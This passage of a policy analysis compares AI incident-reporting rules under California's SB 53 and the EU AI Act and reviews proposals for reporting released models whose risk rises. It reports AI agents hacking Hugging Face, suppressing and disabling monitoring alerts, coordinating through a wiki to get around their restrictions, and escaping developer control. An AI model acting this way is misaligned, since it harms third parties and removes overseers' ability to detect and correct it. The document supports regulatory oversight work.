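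Arnold and Llerena think the last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Almost any gain in ability increases the risk somewhat, and this break-in came nowhere near killing 50 people. But this element requires evidence of risk, not harm. The breach also combined two of the three routes to catastrophe that the law lists, a cyberattack without human oversight and escape from the developer's control. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board the agents were using, and 700 of them joined the attack. A reasonable lawyer could argue either side, partly because the act does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase.

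All the elements must be present, and the company is the first to judge whether they are, so it can decide not to report because one element is doubtful. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone until they have investigated, and a report ought to start that investigation.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The report on the faked logs had not yet appeared. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

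A later discovery at OpenAI may fit the deception category better. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Outsiders cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI also filed a report, because any report would be confidential.

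### A released model that crosses its developer's threshold

Suppose the hypothetical developer's model goes from completing 5 break-in tasks to completing 30, past the company's limit of 20, entirely because a customer wrote better agent software for it. Nobody has been hurt, the model's weights have not changed, and the model has not deceived anyone.

A model exceeding its developer's risk thresholds does not by itself require an incident report in California, because three of the four events defined as critical safety incidents require harm and the fourth requires deception. The 24-hour rule uses the same definition, so it does not apply either.

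SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The invented model is neither new nor modified, so it would not trigger this duty. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it determines whether a modification is substantial. A developer could choose to count a powerful tool it had added itself as a substantial modification, but it could hardly count software that a customer had built without its knowledge.

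If the developer's staff also used the model and the company reassessed the danger of that use, its next internal-use summary might happen to include the score. But the greater danger from a model that is good at hacking comes from its customers, and an accurate summary of internal risks could leave the score out.

Two other provisions give the state some chance of finding out. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could face a penalty if it kept telling customers that the model was below the threshold, though it could avoid this by saying nothing. An employee responsible for assessing or managing such risks may also go to the attorney general, without retaliation by the company, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.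 This is the most direct confidential way for a public authority to learn of the score of 30, but it depends on an employee being willing to report it.

The law is much stricter about changes to the limit than changes to the score. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the invented company raised its limit from 20 to 40, it would have to tell the public within that time, but it would not have to tell anyone if the model exceeded the existing limit.

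The act's definition of an incident does not mention capabilities, which seems to fall short of what the legislature intended. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that timely reporting would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

### What Cal OES has received and done

The number of reports Cal OES has received is not publicly known. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for an incident report. If Cal OES has received no reports, that could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies have ignored the law. The first yearly report should show how many incidents Cal OES has reviewed, but not what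 companies decided not to report.

Developers and members of the public submit reports through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that shares information about cyber threats and coordinates responses to them. The center is a sensible place to send reports of hacking, but it is less obviously suited to judging whether a model has deceived its developer.

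Cal OES must review what developers send and may choose whether to review reports from the public. The act does not authorise the agency to demand more details, inspect a company or order a change. Arnold and Llerena want the state to have investigative powers and authority to write more detailed reporting rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, lists how to sort incident information as a choice California still has to make. One of Ziosi's co-authors has since joined Cal OES.

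The strongest follow-up to the Hugging Face breach relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its poorly secured tests were a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, which could cost it far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta began his inquiry after the companies made the breach public, so the case does not show that a confidential report would have led to similar action.

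### Arguments for the narrow trigger

One reason for a narrow definition is to keep the number of reports manageable. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the legislature drew on, recommended starting with a few tightly defined harms for this reason.

The burden on companies was another concern, and the act's findings state an aim of not placing it on smaller companies behind the frontier. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and her co-authors add that acting too early risks entrenching bad policies, and they see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better ones.

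The definition was also a concession needed to get any law enacted. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Eight of California's members of Congress had urged a veto and called the dangers hypothetical. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom "would sign".

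Arnold and Llerena reply that a report with four short items is a small burden on a company, so the law can use a broad trigger and keep stricter triggers for more demanding disclosures. They also argue that if the law covers only deaths and enormous losses, the government will mostly receive information it would learn anyway. This is a strong objection to a system meant to gather evidence, since a company that has just caused 50 deaths will be in the news before the 15-day reporting deadline.

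Bonta's statement about the lawsuit suggests that a moderately wider reporting trigger would not overwhelm officials. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. If companies had had to report all 80, one official could have read the reports in a few days. There must be other incidents known only to the companies, but the total would still be far smaller than the two million device reports the FDA receives each year.

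Wiener now believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That is hard to judge because the bill never took effect and nobody knows how companies would have interpreted it. Some politicians who opposed the bill, including Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna said regulation should be federal.

### OpenAI's call to widen the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal security.

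This closely describes the Hugging Face breach and would make a repeat easier to detect. It does not address models already on sale whose risk has risen, and the passage Engadget quotes calls for monitoring, not wider reporting to the state.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs could shield OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot afford compliance costs. Kimura's objection applies more to continuous monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, than to a short report after something has gone wrong.

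### The governor's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including some measures from the bill he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings.

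The resulting report, published in November, recommends that companies report more kinds of incident and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The shorter deadline would help officials only if the law covered the event, and its effect would depend on what counts as discovering an incident, which SB 53 does not define. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the breach became public.

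The most drastic proposal would let the state order a company to shut down a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system itself.

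These conditions address several complaints about the federal order against Anthropic in June, which had no public standard of evidence and no end date. According to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. Under the state's proposal, officials would act first and a judge would review the order afterwards. That is faster than requiring a judge's approval first, but a company could lose days of business to a mistaken order.

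A shutdown power is of little use if officials don't know that a model has become dangerous. Wider reporting of lost control would cover events like the Hugging Face breach, but not the hypothetical model that went from completing 5 tasks to 30, because its developer still controls it. Independent testing is the recommendation most likely to reveal that model. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, says the state would license independent organisations to test models at every stage, including deployment. UA.News reports that these organisations would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. An organisation that retested the hypothetical model would tell the state about the increase whether or not the company considered it reportable. But it would have to use the best agent software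 that customers had built, or it might still find that the model completes only 5 tasks.

Staff at such organisations have their own reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

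None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Bauer-Kahan has promised a comprehensive package. Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Congress could still override any resulting law, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

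## The European Union's AI incident reports and model reports

OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face breach, which a California official had said was not reportable in that state. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of event than California's SB 53. Unlike California's rules, the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that follow it to update a confidential document about a powerful model if their argument that its risks are acceptable no longer holds. Of the AI rules now in force, this one comes closest to requiring a report when a model already on sale becomes more dangerous.

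Both kinds of report go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It has been able to fine them only since 2 August 2026.

### Who has to report

The reporting duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can add other models by decision. An American or Chinese company has the same duties as a European one if it offers its model in the EU.

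The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they had already released. Until then, an older model could become more dangerous without its developer having to tell the AI Office.

Most of the detail comes from the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the Commission may reduce fines for signatories that have kept their commitments. A company that does not sign must find another way to show the AI Office that it complies, and can expect more requests for information.

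### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible remedies, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. Article 3(49), quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

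- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition has no equivalent to California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so one death is enough. But it lists only harms that have already happened, and it applies to AI systems (finished products), not the models inside them.

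The Commission's guidelines partly address this. They apply the definition to models and add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks. This phrase clearly covers an attack on the developer, but it less clearly covers an attack by the developer's model on somebody else, which is what happened to Hugging Face. The Code is clearer because it sets a deadline for cases in which a model's involvement led to a cyberattack.

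A lawyer might also try to argue that the Commission's wording covers a serious jailbreak. The Commission justifies its addition partly by the Act's requirement that developers keep their models secure, and *Recital 115* lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things this security should take into account. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards might have been reportable in Europe on that reading, but the Commission's own examples do not include such a case.

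The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them must be prepared to argue its case in court. Companies have little other guidance, as the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, not the one for general-purpose models. The Commission did publish a form for reporting serious incidents with general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

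### Deadlines and follow-up reports

The Act sets no number of days, so the Code supplies deadlines that depend on what the model's involvement led to.

| What happened | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
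| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and they also apply if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the event. Companies get longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading.

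The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company must send an updated report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 June that one of its agents has broken into another company's server. Its initial report is due by 6 June. If it reports that day, an interim report is due by 4 July. If it repairs the damage and fixes its safeguards on 20 July, the final report is due by 18 September. The EU's software law also ties the final deadline to a remedy, but here reports are due every four weeks while a case is unresolved, which keeps it from being forgotten.

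The invented developer whose model went from solving 5 break-in tasks to solving 30 would not have to file any of these reports, because neither a crossed threshold nor a near miss counts as an incident. These reports include near misses only as background, when the developer can reasonably connect them to an incident it is already reporting.

### What a model report contains

The Code requires developers to give the AI Office a model report for each covered model by the time the model goes on sale. Developers may redact only what national security law requires them to. They do not need approval to release a model, and the AI Office may be reading the report for the first time when customers start using the model.

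The most important part of the model report is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable. This is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, describe how it decided to go ahead, and give all the test results needed to understand the risks. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials do not have to rely on the developer's summary. Officials can ask for more samples.

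The justification must be based on measurable levels of risk, which the Code calls tiers and which resemble the thresholds companies already set for themselves. For the most serious risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation), the developer must define tiers by what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities, those abilities improve after the assessment, or people get around the safeguards.

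In the hypothetical case, the developer might tell the AI Office that its model solves 5 of the 100 tasks, that better agent software might raise this to 15, and that the risk is acceptable up to a score of 20. It might list a score above 20 as a condition under which this argument would no longer hold.

### The duty to update it

Signatories must update a model report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". Both quoted phrases affect which cases require an update.

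*Reasonable grounds to believe* is a lower standard than the determination that American aviation law requires of a manufacturer. A developer does not have to reach a conclusion or show that anyone was harmed. If the evidence in Boeing's files contradicted its review of the faulty alert, that review might not have been enough to avoid a duty worded like this one.

A developer that doesn't examine its models will seldom find grounds for a report, so the Code requires signatories to keep testing. They must run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which may depend on time, how many people have access, or how much computing power and which tools the model can use. They must also monitor models on the market and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators may publish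 their findings, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The lighter tests are a weak point because they do not have to meet the Code's full standards.

The trigger is the failure of the developer's justification, which makes it broader than a capability threshold. If a developer argued that a model was safe because it couldn't do something, a higher score undermines the argument. If it argued that strong filters would contain a dangerous model, a reliable way past the filters undermines the argument, even though the model's abilities are the same. But the developer writes the justification, and one that said "our safeguards would contain a model that solved 60 tasks" would still hold if the model solved 30. The AI Office has the justification and the list of conditions that would defeat it from the day of release, and can object to either.

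*Materially undermined* leaves the most room for disagreement, because the Code does not define "materially". A developer whose model goes from 5 tasks to 18, with a limit of 20, has used up most of its safety margin but could still argue that the justification holds.

The Code does give examples of sufficient grounds, and they match the ways in which a released model's risk can rise surprisingly well.

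| How the risk rises | Matching example in the Code |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | A material change in abilities through further training |
| Outsiders build better tools or agent software | A material change through additional tools, or in how others build the model into their systems |
| Users spend more computing power on each answer | A material change through more computing power |
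| New tests show that the old ones understated the danger | Better evaluation methods, or evidence that the assessment was inaccurate |
| Different or more people use the model | A material change in the model's use |
| Somebody steals the weights | A serious incident |
| Somebody finds a way past the safeguards | No example names this, but a near miss or one of the developer's own listed conditions could cover it |

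The gap in the last row is odd because the Code elsewhere gives weakening safeguards as a reason for a company to reassess its whole safety framework. The general clause should still cover a bypass, since the list contains only examples.

Incidents and near misses also count if they involve "a similar model", which can be another company's. If a developer learns that people have bypassed a rival's filters, and its own model has similar abilities, it may have to reconsider its report. No other regime described so far makes one company's failure a reason for its competitors to report. This rule works only if competitors hear about the failure, but incident reports are confidential.

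### How soon the AI Office would know

The Code is much less demanding about speed. A developer should finish an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it, then send it to the AI Office within five business days of its own managers approving it. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version at once and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The update must be complete before customers get the new version only if the developer made the change deliberately, as with an upgrade.

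Suppose a customer of the invented developer publishes powerful agent software on 1 March. In the developer's next scheduled test, on 1 May, the model scores 30. The Code requires a full new risk assessment, which takes eight weeks, and managers approve the updated report on Friday 26 June. The AI Office receives it by Friday 3 July, four months after the software appeared and nine weeks after the developer knew the score. If the same model had broken into a server, the AI Office would have received a report within five days.

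During those nine weeks, a developer that no longer finds a model's risks acceptable must take appropriate measures under the Code, which can include restricting the model, adding safeguards or withdrawing it. But the developer alone decides which measures are enough, and officials cannot question its decision until they hear about it. Eight weeks may also be too short or too long an estimate for the assessment, because nobody has established what a reasonable time is.

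A developer must also send an update at least every six months for models that are among its most capable on the market. OpenAI's six-monthly review and its exemption for models about to be superseded come from this rule. The developer also doesn't have to send an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if the model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed. When better models replace an older one, the six-month requirement no longer applies to it, and only the "materially undermined" clause covers it.

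Two less noticed provisions give officials information earlier. Each signatory must estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any change to the framework within five business days of confirming the change, and explain how and why the framework changed. This second requirement would cover changes like Anthropic's two clarifications of its research threshold. Officials would learn of such a change after the decision, as the public does, but they would also see any passages the company left out of the published version.

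### Who may see the reports

Article 78 of the Act governs confidentiality, and the Code applies it to everything that signatories send. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, intellectual property, and public safety and security. The Act's explanation of the rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, adds national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. These are reasons for officials to keep reports confidential, but they are not a promise that the Commission won't use a report against the company that filed it. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this gives companies less protection than the American cyber incident law gives hacked organisations.

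National authorities may also receive incident reports where appropriate. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material. The Code does not require a public summary of incident reports or provide for an anonymised yearly report like the one California will publish. However, the Commission, unlike California, has been willing to tell journalists whether a particular company has filed a report.

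### What the Commission can do with a report

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models itself, require them to add safeguards, and order them to take a model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

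According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a request for information must state its legal basis and a deadline, and a company can be fined just for ignoring it or giving misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office that its developer has broken the Act.

Unlike Cal OES, the AI Office has the power to test models, which matters most when a risk rises after release. If it had the staff and a reason to choose the invented model over others, it could test that model with customers' agent software and find the score of 30 without waiting for the developer.

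### Hugging Face, DseWiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's notice to the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach is the best-known report under the Act so far. The company had said publicly by 21 July that its models were responsible, so the Code's five-day deadline would have expired by 26 July. The filing date is not public.

The next case came from outside researchers. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki written by software developers, as a message board. They stored results, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. According to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, four investigators counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. That is about 280 a day for more than seven weeks, which a company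 monitoring its agents' web use might have been expected to notice.

On 7 September, after the investigators had published their findings, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. EFE presented this as a report about DseWiki, but eleven days later Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the German site. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or Euractiv may have relied on an answer given before OpenAI filed. The conflict is hard to settle from outside because officials confirm that reports exist without identifying them.

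Euractiv's article was mainly about a different incident. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

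Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That seems likely, but the company may have been right. Nobody was hurt in either case, and neither RubyGems nor DseWiki is obviously critical infrastructure. An attempted attack that fails, or that nobody can confirm, looks more like a near miss than a serious cybersecurity breach. But near misses are grounds for updating a model report if they involve that model or a similar one. So the Commission could ask OpenAI whether it revised any model report after RubyGems, and it would not be enough for the company to answer that nothing serious had happened.

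Anthropic has also filed reports. Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given the models real internet access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents of this kind.

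### From questions to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some press reports gave the figure of 30 alongside news of the runaway agents, which made the safety inquiry look larger than it was.

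Virkkunen gave journalists in Lisbon a fuller account, which ECO published on 9 November in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the first questions, and on 6 November the AI Office sent them new ones about the incidents themselves, asking how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She said the office had received incident reports but did not have the overall picture. She also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

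Her remark points to two faults. The first is that the Code's deadlines never start if a company does not know that its agent has attacked someone. Signatories are supposed to prevent this by tracking relevant information before anything goes wrong, and by searching police reports, news stories and social media for signs of their models. A company that does so might still first hear of an incident from a journalist. The second fault is that reports on individual incidents do not show the total number. A company that reports its worst case and decides that nine others are not serious does not tell the AI Office how often its agents escape.

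Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position two days later.

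Other accounts say the AI Office had already opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta wrote in late November that it had done so after finding OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. They relied on an October Euronews report and may have meant the information requests. The Commission's description of the procedure is the better guide to its legal status.

Timing may also complicate any fine, because the RubyGems, DseWiki and Hugging Face incidents all took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The guidelines say that from then on it will fine companies that are not fully compliant "on that date". That would seem to include a company that still owed a report in August, but one that had filed late, before August, might argue that it is not covered. American politics is a further complication, since Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of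 using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested

The companies' agents escaped during tests or internal work, and the Act has an exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, cites Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8), which excludes them from the scope of the Act. On this argument, the developer of an unreleased model that hacks another company during a test would not yet have to report anything. By mid-October, lawyers were disputing how far the Act applied to the incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

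The Commission's guidelines support reading the Act as covering models before release. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run and including everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. Developers must assess and reduce the risks throughout. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which the company may learn before training starts. That duty would make little sense if the Act applied to models only after release.

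The exemption's reach may depend on which model was involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, was already on sale, so the words "before they are placed on the market" don't describe it. OpenAI had turned off its usual filters for the test, but the Code counts versions without safeguards as part of the same model. The unreleased model is a harder case. If its developer later sells it, the guidelines would treat the test as an early part of the model's life, and the developer would apparently have owed a report on an incident that was not reportable when it happened. If the developer never sells it, the exemption may apply permanently, even though the harm to the victim would be the same.

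The Commission may be able to avoid the question. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would breach a different duty from the duty to report. The Commission can examine many assessments from a developer that sells one powerful model while testing another.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, because the breach caused none of the harms in Article 3(49) and the Commission's extension to cybersecurity is not binding. A company that is unsure has some reason to report anyway, since reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing and failing to report can bring a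 fine of up to 3% of turnover.

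## Proposals for reporting a released model whose risk has risen

No AI law now in force guarantees that a regulator will promptly learn when a model already on sale exceeds its developer's own risk threshold. Researchers and the AI industry have proposed other approaches, but three of the four below would either not cover this case or let the company decide whether to report it.

### Reporting anything that weakens the safety case

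Ortega (2025) proposed in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model. This is a safety case limited to the most serious dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. It consists of specific claims, each with evidence. One claim might be that the model cannot help a competent programmer with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. The evidence might be an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it. After release, the developer would have to report "any event which weakens a claim" in the case within 24 hours of discovering it.

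Ortega, who works at the safety lab Apollo Research, took the idea from industries that report a failed safeguard even when it wasn't needed. In 2024 an American nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment building had been out of service for eight hours. The building holds back radiation if the reactor core melts, but nothing suggested that a meltdown was imminent. American laboratories must also report within 24 hours if an engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill.

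The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega objects that the people on duty may not know enough about, say, water treatment plants to judge what is plausible. They can more easily compare the event with a list of claims the company wrote in advance.

The agency that received the report could coordinate an emergency response, demand documents and access to the model, and order changes at any developer with the same weakness. In Ortega's scenario, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare a phishing attack on staff at an electricity grid. Because the developer had claimed in its case that the model's guardrails would withstand jailbreaks, it phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, it opens an investigation, which finds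 a new jailbreak. It then orders other developers that had overlooked this kind of attack to amend their cases too.

The design rewards a developer for claiming as little as possible, because a case with three claims can fail in fewer ways than one with thirty. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency check before release that each case includes broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would stop a developer from leaving out hacking, but it brings back the vagueness that Ortega wanted to avoid, since people can argue for a long time about whether an event weakens a claim containing the word "unacceptable". The agency would do better to require some numerical claims, for example that the model scores below 50% on a named test with the best agent software available.

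Ortega also leaves to later research how strong evidence must be to count as weakening a claim and how hard a developer must look for such evidence. The second gap is more serious because the rule does not require developers to retest.

### Sorting incidents through eight gates

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out to decide which AI incidents are serious enough that governments should involve other countries. Their framework is a sequence of gates:

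1. Assessors discard the incident if AI was not a cause.
2. They discard it if it falls in an excluded field, such as military use.
3. They escalate it at once if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody stole a model's weights, or if a developer lost control of a model. They do not need evidence of harm.
4. If it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, they assess the whole group together.
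5. They identify the kind of harm and rate it on a five-level scale, on which the top two levels count as severe.
6. They consider whether containing the incident needs international coordination.
7. They consider whether permanent damage in one country would affect others.
8. They consider whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems.

An incident falls into one of three classes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

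The team tried the framework on ten incidents. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. It directly escalated a Chinese state-linked group's use of Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure. In another incident, researchers broke into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. The team issued an alert for this one because it had led to little harm but could have led to a great deal.

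The discarded cases are more worrying for anyone who wants early warnings. The team discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. It also discarded an allegation that OpenAI had not told the authorities about the violent conversations of a user who later carried out a school shooting. The company may have had a warning of the shooting, even though AI did not cause it.

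This test is weak evidence that the framework works, because the people who designed the gates also chose and judged the incidents. Gomez and colleagues say that other assessors might have decided differently. Two of the escalations also depended on judgement. The team reports that a large number of fake sexual images and a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users both passed the severity gate once it had grouped the individual cases, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm.

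In their project summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado identify three design patterns in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 that could cause officials to miss or misclassify incidents.

The first pattern is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see a thief copy its model's weights but cannot see what the thief does with them, while those who could see the harm do not know about the danger. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". The second is judging each incident alone. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and a rule applied to one image at a time would not account for the total. EU financial firms, by contrast, must add together computer failures that share a cause. The third is using legal terms as thresholds. Few engineers could decide quickly whether an event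 was an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

The later paper adds a fourth pattern, in which event-based rules cannot capture a harm that is always present. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and no single incident marks the start of this harm. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies report an abnormal rise above an agreed baseline, much as European device makers do for false alarms.

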